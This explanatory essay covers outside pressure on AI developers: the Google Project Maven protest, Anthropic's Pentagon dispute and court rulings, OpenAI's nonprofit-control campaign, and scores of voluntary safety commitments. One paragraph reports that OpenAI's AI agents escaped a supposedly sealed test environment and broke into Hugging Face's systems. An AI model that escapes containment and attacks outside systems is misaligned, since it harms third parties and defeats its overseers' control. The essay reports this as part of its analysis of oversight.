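Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, used machine learning to identify people and vehicles in drone video. Google supplied software and expertise. It described the work as non-offensive, but many employees feared that the military would use the analysis to choose targets. In the spring of 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. They wrote, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," and asked him to cancel the project and adopt a public policy of never building warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned, and more than a thousand academics supported the protest in an open letter.

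On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Gizmodo reported that she called the backlash terrible for the company. Six days later Pichai published AI principles. He promised that Google would not build weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. Google would still work with armed forces in areas including cybersecurity, training and veterans' health care.

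The evidence that this protest changed a decision is unusually good. The employees asked for something specific, Google did most of it within months, no law required it, and an executive attributed the decision to the backlash. It is less clear how much money Google gave up. Press reports put the contract at a minimum of $9 million, which was trivial for Google, but leaked emails suggested the work might grow to $250 million a year. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the necessary certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

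The employees were not strictly outsiders, since Google paid them and many owned its shares. The academics were outsiders, but they had no way to penalize Google for ignoring them. The protest probably worked because good AI researchers were scarce. Rivals would have hired the people who left, and a reputation for making weapons would have put off recruits. Google would have risked losing staff and recruits for a small contract. If it had broken its promise a year later, the same employees could have protested again.

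### Why Google dropped the promise

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of things it would not build. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for AI leadership in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security, among other goals. Google now promised appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, a standard that a weapon could meet.

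By then, Google stood to lose more business by keeping its promise. In December 2022 it had become one of four companies sharing Pentagon cloud work worth up to $9 billion, so it had a military customer to keep. OpenAI had removed its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its Llama models to US defence agencies that November, so a company that still refused weapons work would leave it to these competitors.

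Google also had less to lose by breaking its promise. Its parent company announced 12,000 job cuts in 2023, which weakened employees' threats to leave. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. That year, about 200 employees of its AI laboratory signed a letter asking Google to end military contracts, without success. In terms of the two racing labs, Google now faced a larger prize and a smaller penalty for bad conduct. Some people had also changed their minds for moral reasons. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it was easier to argue that refusing to arm a democracy could be wrong. Hassabis and Manyika may have believed this, but the argument also suited a company that wanted defence contracts.

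Google has since taken on more military work. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. In December Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. In April 2026 hundreds of Google employees urged Pichai to refuse classified military work. The same week, The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement covering "any lawful government purpose". According to the report, both sides agreed that the AI was not meant for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google got no veto over lawful operations. Google employees had won a similar dispute in 2018, when they had more bargaining power and the company had less to lose.

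### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic never objected to military work in general. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model, so it had to trust the Pentagon to keep to the contract.

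In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's name for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which the government had previously done only to companies tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to national security, rather than a danger to it, and use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply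 it without the restrictions.

Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He gave different reasons for the two exceptions. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House quoted by Crux, explained that agencies have mostly not analysed such data because they lack the staff. AI removes that obstacle, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans' privacy much less than it used to.

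Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly that today's models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said he had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable. A red line is a use that a company says it will refuse whatever the price. Anthropic's position on surveillance is a red line, but its position on weapons is closer to "not yet", like Axon's on face recognition.

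At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label the same day and told defence contractors to stop all business with the company. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as covering only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. He also offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the military moved to other systems, and apologised for the tone of an angry internal post that had leaked.

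The two limits left room for a great deal of warfare. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, the US military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. After the talks had collapsed, it also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Neither limit would help critics who think a war is unjust.

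### What Anthropic lost and gained

Anthropic risked losing a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. That is little more than one day of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, though its revenue was much smaller in February. Government agencies account for less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. If Anthropic had lost only the contract, the refusal would have cost it fairly little.

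The label was a bigger threat, because many of Anthropic's business customers also work for the Pentagon. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reported in October that Anthropic says the blacklisting has lost it billions of dollars in business. No court has confirmed that estimate, and Anthropic has a reason to exaggerate the damage because it is suing over it. But Anthropic also warned investors of harm to its business in its prospectus, where exaggeration would not have helped sell shares. According to Nolan, it warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, even if Anthropic won in court.

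The publicity also brought in customers. The day after Trump's post, Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps, and some ChatGPT users cancelled their subscriptions over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic's revenue growth and record share sale suggest that the label did not cripple the company, but they don't show that the refusal was profitable. Business customers also wanted better models, and Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute.

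Whether the refusal was a sacrifice depends mostly on what Amodei could expect on 26 February. He knew about both threats, because he listed them in his statement. He may have hoped for sympathy from the public and his own researchers, but he could not have counted on it to make up for losing every customer that sells to the military. Anthropic therefore made a costlier choice than the one the Pentagon offered it. But it was not equally firm about every promise, since it dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally that same month.

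### The terms OpenAI and others accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Altman said it reflected a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, two principles much like Anthropic's exceptions. But the contract language OpenAI published let the Pentagon use the company's models for all lawful purposes. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control.

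That condition may not rule out much. US law does not forbid autonomous weapons, as Crux explains, and Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 government paper describes "appropriate" as a flexible term. OpenAI answered that its contract referred to the policies in force when it signed, so the Pentagon could not weaken the limits by rewriting those policies later. But this does not restrict any weapon that those policies already allowed.

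OpenAI also argued that it could enforce its rules better. Its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software, and employees with security clearances would stay involved. Anthropic had a clearer prohibition but could not see whether the Pentagon was obeying it. A weaker rule may protect people better than a strict but unenforceable one if the company can enforce it and is willing to upset its customer.

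After criticism from the public and its own staff, OpenAI added an explicit ban in early March on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The ban is probably the clearest benefit of the dispute outside Anthropic. It gave critics part of what they wanted, and the Pentagon accepted a limit that resembled one it had refused from Anthropic. How much the ban prevents depends on how "intentionally" is interpreted and on whether analysing data that the government has bought counts as surveillance.

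xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" in February, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies with agreements for classified work by May. In June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described plans to finish moving the classified work within weeks.

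Anthropic's refusal therefore did not deprive the Pentagon of AI. If the new suppliers allow what Anthropic would not, the refusal kept Claude out of those uses without stopping them. This supports the prediction that "someone worse would build it", at least for the supply of models to the military, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should have agreed. If it had, the public might never have learned what the Pentagon was asking for, and OpenAI would have had less reason to tighten its terms.

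### The theologians' brief

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 13 March fourteen Catholic scholars filed a friend-of-the-court brief, in which people outside a case offer the judge arguments. Charles Camosy, Joseph Vukov, Brian Boyd and Brian Green wrote most of it. According to OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown*, the scholars said Anthropic had acted as "a responsible and moral corporate citizen".

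They objected to mass surveillance because it turns people's relationships into data for the state. They also appealed to subsidiarity, since mass surveillance moves the power to judge people from local officials, who know something about their lives, to a distant authority that doesn't. Such a system can treat an innocent person as a suspect without anyone nearby being able to correct the mistake.

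The scholars went further than Anthropic on weapons. Catholic just war teaching permits an attack only if someone has judged that the force is proportionate to a legitimate military aim and respects the immunity of noncombatants. The brief treats these judgments as acts of practical wisdom, which pattern matching cannot replace. An autonomous weapon fails this test because no human has made these judgments about the particular attack. The scholars therefore oppose such weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable", a position close to the pope's.

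They also argued that these weapons obscure responsibility. If no human takes part in a bad decision, Vukov asked, "whom do you blame?" The commander who launched the weapon could be to blame, since armies already hold officers responsible for missiles they can't call back. But an officer who fires a missile has chosen its target, while one who sends out a machine to find its own targets has judged only that it will probably choose well, and may not know whom it will kill. Nobody would have decided that the particular person it killed should die, even if the officer was to blame for sending it.

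The harder objection is that an autonomous weapon might kill half as many civilians as soldiers would in the same battle. Banning it would then sacrifice innocent lives to keep a human in the decision. The scholars could reply that this comparison leaves out other effects, such as wars that start more easily or move too fast for anyone to stop, and the brief does warn about speed. But if they mean that the weapon would be wrong whatever its effects, they have to accept those deaths. Anthropic's argument from reliability avoids this difficulty, but Anthropic would have no objection left if the weapons became reliable and had proper oversight. Green told Crux that the Church and the company might disagree on this later, but "for now our visions align".

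The brief came two weeks after the refusal, so it could only support a decision Anthropic had already made. Camosy and Green, who co-wrote it, had talked with Anthropic before the refusal as part of the company's consultations with religious thinkers. Those conversations can't have produced the two limits either, because the limits had applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude from the start. The Pentagon began using the government version in March 2025, months before Olah went looking for a theologian. The conversations might have strengthened Anthropic's resolve in February, but nobody involved has said so.

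### Who should limit lawful military use?

The Pentagon's objection is that a private company should not decide how the military uses a tool within the law. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and courts can enforce them. Nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a more practical complaint to CNBC on 20 November. The companies that supply the military include weapons makers, he said, and a supplier whose terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management is a risk to them. (His list is longer than the two exceptions on which, according to the district court, the talks broke down.)

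Leo's worry about a few people deciding an AI's morality partly supports the Pentagon's position. If three or four companies made all the best models and agreed on the same limits, they could in effect set part of the country's defence policy.

Anthropic replied that it left military decisions to the military and was setting conditions only on what it sold. A supplier that refuses to sell for a certain use doesn't stop the government from buying elsewhere, as the Pentagon went on to do. Anthropic also knows more than its customer about how its models fail, and most people would want a manufacturer to refuse to sell its product for a use it believes is unsafe. This safety argument supports the weapons exception better than the surveillance one, because Anthropic's main complaint about surveillance was that the law permits too much, and engineers have no special authority on that question.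 They are still entitled, like other citizens, to refuse to take part in something they think is wrong.

The Pentagon's strongest reply is that a military that has built its planning around one supplier can't replace it quickly, and a model that refuses an order during a battle could get people killed. But Anthropic had disclosed its limits in advance, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco made much the same point when she temporarily blocked the label and Trump's order in late March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as writing that if the chain of command was the concern, the department "could just stop using Claude".

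### Two courts, two answers

Lin's temporary order left the dispute unresolved because Hegseth had labelled Anthropic under two different laws, and the company had to challenge the labels in separate courts. The Pentagon's technology chief said at the time that the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Anthropic's supporters included secular groups that rarely agree with each other. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and the libertarian Cato Institute both joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

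On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties. She noted that immediately after calling Anthropic a danger, the Pentagon had continued to pursue a contract with the company, with the message "we are very close here". Her ruling protects a company that speaks out, but it does not oblige the government to buy from one that refuses a request.

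On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that someone might manipulate a product the government relies on. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling, so the label did not require a hostile motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why". They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and within the contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation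 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The ruling leaves Claude available to civilian agencies, but the Pentagon can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the government "only had to win once". If the ruling stands, any developer that builds refusals into a model and sells it to the Pentagon could also be designated a supply chain risk. A church or campaigner asking a developer to adopt a red line would then be asking it to risk its business with defence contractors as well as its contract with the government.

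Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that Catholic theologians supported it again a week later, this time alongside former national security officials, including Leon Panetta, who once ran the CIA. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Neither side seemed close to a settlement in late November. The day after Anthropic's stock market debut, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Anthropic had kept both exceptions for nine months after the deadline.

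## The campaign over OpenAI's nonprofit control

The Pentagon used its leverage to punish a company that had refused it on moral grounds, but in OpenAI's case state officials' leverage helped campaigners who had a moral objection. OpenAI began as a charity, and American states supervise charities. In 2025 campaigners asked two state attorneys general to stop OpenAI from ending the charity's control over its business, and the company backed down.

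### A business inside a charity

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory because they feared that a company answerable to investors would develop powerful AI for the investors' benefit. The laboratory originally aimed to help society by making its findings public and royalty-free, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*.

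The research soon needed more money than donors gave. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, and its total investment exceeded $13 billion by 2024. It got no seat on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI capped Microsoft's share of the profits at 100 times its initial investment. Profits above the investors' caps would go to the nonprofit. Altman later testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported.

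The nonprofit's board formally controlled the business, but that control proved hard to use. In November 2023 the board fired Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

A year later, investors put in another $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary company with no cap on profits. OpenAI proposed this change in December 2024. A new public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic also has, would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and pay for charitable work in areas such as health and education, but it would no longer control the business.

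The change would have mattered whenever caution would have cost the company money. Suppose a new model looked very profitable but slightly dangerous. Under the old structure, a board with a duty to the charity's mission could hold the model back, and investors had no vote. Under the December plan, the company's directors would have had to weigh the danger against the shareholders' financial interests, and the charity would have been one shareholder among several.

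### What the campaigners asked for

The consumer group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to look into OpenAI's nonprofit status in January 2024. On 9 April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Besides its concerns about AI, the coalition did not want private investors to cheaply acquire technology worth hundreds of billions of dollars that a charity had developed. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

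Later that April a second group published an open letter, "Not For Private Gain", addressed to Bonta and to Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware. Ten former OpenAI employees signed it. Its best-known signatories were scientists and economists rather than clergy, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. The signatories argued that the charity existed to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, so no payment could compensate it for losing control of a company building advanced AI.

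OpenAI could have met much of the coalition's demand by giving the nonprofit more shares. The open letter's demand was harder to meet because it required the company to leave someone in charge who could overrule its investors.

### Why two state officials could stop the plan

A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, even if its directors later think of a more profitable use for them. The intended beneficiaries, in OpenAI's case all of humanity, usually can't sue to enforce this, so state attorneys general act for them. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Bonta's office eventually signed with OpenAI, cites a state law that makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charities and protecting their assets, including charities incorporated elsewhere that do business in California. OpenAI is headquartered in California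 and incorporated in Delaware, so Jennings had authority too.

Either official could have asked a court to block the transfer of control, though charity law did not let them tell OpenAI how to build a safe model. Few investors would want to put billions into a company whose structure a judge might undo, so OpenAI needed both officials to say that they would not object.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the reversal to "prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Each account presents its source favorably, but both indicate that the attorneys general influenced the decision.

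The campaigners' part is harder to establish. The open letter appeared about two weeks before the reversal, and both attorneys general had begun their reviews in 2024, so the letter can't have started them. Public Citizen's request came early enough to have helped prompt them. The letter may still have influenced what the officials demanded, since the final deal protected the nonprofit's control as well as money.

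OpenAI also used the legal system against its critics. During 2025 it served subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing it and owned a competitor, was behind the groups. It had some reason to ask, because one of them, Encode, had filed a brief opposing the restructuring in Musk's lawsuit. But Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said the subpoena also demanded his private messages about a California AI safety bill, and that Musk did not fund the group. Answering a subpoena is expensive for a small organisation, and others may have decided that criticising OpenAI was not worth the risk. Calvin was still co-writing critical reports on the company in September 2026.

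### The October 2025 agreement

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The new public benefit corporation has no cap on profits. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft received 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure* (2025). By the end of the year the foundation's holdings, including rights to further shares, were worth about $167 billion. That made the foundation the largest US charity by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

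The foundation's percentage stake falls when OpenAI sells new shares, but its control doesn't depend on the size of that stake. It holds special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission. On questions of safety or security, the directors must consider only the mission, not what shareholders would gain or lose.

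The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require precautions, including halting a release, even when a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a member of that board. The committee had its authority to require precautions before the agreement, but the attorneys general made that authority harder to take away. The foundation must now notify Bonta before any material change to it, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes about the agreement. This gives the promises a means of enforcement that the Rome Call lacks.

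The mission-only rule leaves a lot to the directors' judgment. A director who thinks only of humanity's benefit could still vote for a risky release on the grounds that someone worse would otherwise build the same system.

### Has the committee used its power?

Most of what the public knows about the committee's record comes from Musk's lawsuit, in which he accused Altman and others of "stealing a charity" and asked the court to remove Altman and undo the restructuring. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by the campaign that grew out of the open letter, quotes this testimony as encouraging but adds that the dates and reasons are still unknown.

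The two delays are the best evidence that the power is more than a formality. But they may have happened before 2026, and outsiders can't tell how much they affected OpenAI without knowing whether they lasted a day or three months.

Musk lost his case six days after Kolter testified. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that the jury found he had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims. The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and Musk said he would appeal. Bonta and Jennings had obtained more from OpenAI than Musk did, without going to trial.

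A more serious test came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a supposedly sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity with the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack. The committee's best-known power, halting a release, would not have helped because the escape happened before any release. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, but it can use that authority only if it hears about problems in time.

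The committee may lack the staff to find out for itself. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaigners found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the foundation's legal duties. Still, the remark suggests that the foundation's leaders think of it mainly as a donor.

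The two boards also share most of their members. The agreement required a second director who would sit only on the foundation's board, and in September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board, according to the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card*. If the foundation ever voted on dismissing the company's directors, most of the people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

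### Control and money

One interpretation is that a moral argument succeeded because officials could enforce it. OpenAI had announced a plan that its investors wanted, but it left the nonprofit in control after outsiders asked it to. This meets the definition of constraint better than most of the cases so far, although charity law explains the reversal at least as well as the moral argument does.

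Critics think that OpenAI kept the form of nonprofit control and got the investment terms it wanted. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim was too strong even then, since the board had tried to remove Altman, and Kolter's testimony about the delays has weakened it further. But the failure of that attempt also supports Weissman's suspicion that legal power is of little use to a board when the staff and the largest investor oppose it.

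The nonprofit's powers do not seem to have worried investors much. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment two months after the deal. By November 2026 OpenAI was finishing a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Investors may think a cautious board is good for business, or they may expect the board never to do anything expensive. Either way, keeping the nonprofit in control appears to have hurt OpenAI less than it might have feared in 2024.

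The nonprofit gave up a great deal in return. If OpenAI had become so profitable that all its investors reached their caps, every further dollar would have gone to the nonprofit. Now the nonprofit gets roughly a quarter, however profitable the company becomes. It loses most if OpenAI succeeds on the scale it hopes for. If OpenAI doesn't, the caps might never have been reached, and the nonprofit is better off with shares whose value it can start spending now. Soon after the deal, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to the charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the first plan. That seems about right, since the campaigners preserved a power that the company had meant to abolish but not the limits on profit.

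The officials who helped the campaign had other interests too. The California agreement praises the jobs OpenAI has created in the state, and its first clause commits the company to keeping its headquarters there. The officials also have less bargaining power now. Before October 2025 OpenAI needed their consent, but now, if they think it has broken the agreement, they will have to prove it. Bonta's office is investigating the Hugging Face attack, and the investigation may show how far the office is willing to go.

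Campaigners can't easily repeat this success with other developers. Google, Meta and Anthropic have never been charities, so an attorney general who received the same letter about any of them would have had nothing to enforce under charity law.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its own body to give people without shares a say. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, according to Financial Express. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, and under the original rules the trustees elect their successors. Christiano was one of the first five, and left in 2024 to work for the US government.

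The trust's power is indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, so trustees who wanted him gone would have to elect directors willing to do it. They would also have to rely on directors to block the release of a model they thought too dangerous. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee, but it is part of the company's board. Mowshowitz judged from the share-sale filing that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

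Anthropic's trustees have one advantage over the OpenAI Foundation because they don't gain when their company does. If OpenAI's value fell by a tenth because it held back a model, the foundation would lose about $17 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. Its directors will know about that potential loss when they decide questions of safety, though they may not consider it.

They have less protection from the company itself, though, since the founders and employees together can overrule them. No state official supervises the trust on the public's behalf the way Bonta supervises the foundation.

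There is no publicly known case of the trust overruling Anthropic. The directors it elected may have agreed with the founders, or any disagreements may have stayed private. The trust can also work without open conflict if executives drop plans they expect the trustees to oppose. The campaigners have asked OpenAI to say when its committee delayed a model and why, and Anthropic could publish the same kind of record for its trustees.

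## Voluntary safety commitments and how well they were kept

A San Francisco court can settle disputes about OpenAI's agreement with California, but most of AI developers' safety promises are voluntary, with no court to enforce them. Developers helped write these commitments, and wrote some of them alone, so they can hardly object that outsiders asked for the impossible. A company that breaks such commitments is unlikely to accept stricter limits because a bishop or a philosopher asks it to.

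### What the companies promised

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, to share what they learned about risks, and to guard their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). They also promised to reward outsiders for finding flaws, help people identify AI-generated content, and report publicly on what their models could do and how safe they were. The last two commitments, to study risks to society and to help with its greatest challenges, would have been hard for any large AI company to break.

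The promises were to last until regulations covered the same issues. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text covered only models more powerful overall than anything already released, so it did not cover a new model slightly weaker than the best rival's. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own best model.

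Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that sixteen companies made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. More joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, its own rules on which safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further or releases it. The framework had to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model it couldn't keep below that level. This went much further than anything in the White House list because keeping the promise could mean giving up a product, although each company chose its own threshold.

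Neither the promises made at a British summit in 2023 nor the later Seoul commitments carried a penalty. At the British summit, four developers agreed to let the government's AI safety institute test their models before release. By late April 2024 three had yet to do so, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited. The Seoul signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by February 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft by then, gave itself three more months to finish, and missed that deadline too, which drew some bad press.

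Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Outsiders had some influence on that first framework. Anthropic (2023) credited the general idea to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities. They were technical experts whom the company already respected, and they offered it a method it could use, which is easier to accept than a demand to stop.

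### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues examined whether the sixteen companies had kept their commitments to the White House. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded with an excerpt from the commitments. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met it. The researchers did not count leaks or press reports.

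The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17%, or 8 of a possible 48 points across three indicators and sixteen companies. Eleven companies scored zero there.

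A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, though it may still have done so. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they protect their model weights from theft. Some of the companies with zeros largely don't develop models, so they may have few weights to protect. The researchers acknowledge these limits, but argue that companies that made such a public promise could say more about how they kept it without harming their security or profits.

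The high scores also need careful interpretation, because they can't show that the commitments caused any of the companies' conduct. A company earned a point for advancing AI safety research, for instance, which OpenAI and Anthropic would have done without any promise to the president. Wang and colleagues recommended that future signatories publish a report, perhaps six months later, explaining what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. The White House had not arranged to collect such reports or to check on the companies in any other way.

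### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which helped the Vatican organise its October meeting, grades the companies about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven volunteer experts compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gave letter grades on the American scale.

| Company | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 |
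|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Mistral | F | not graded |

The worst area was existential safety, which concerns whether a company could keep control of AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. The best grade there was a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI shared, and Google DeepMind got a D. (The summary's text puts the ceiling at C−, but the table has nothing above D+.)

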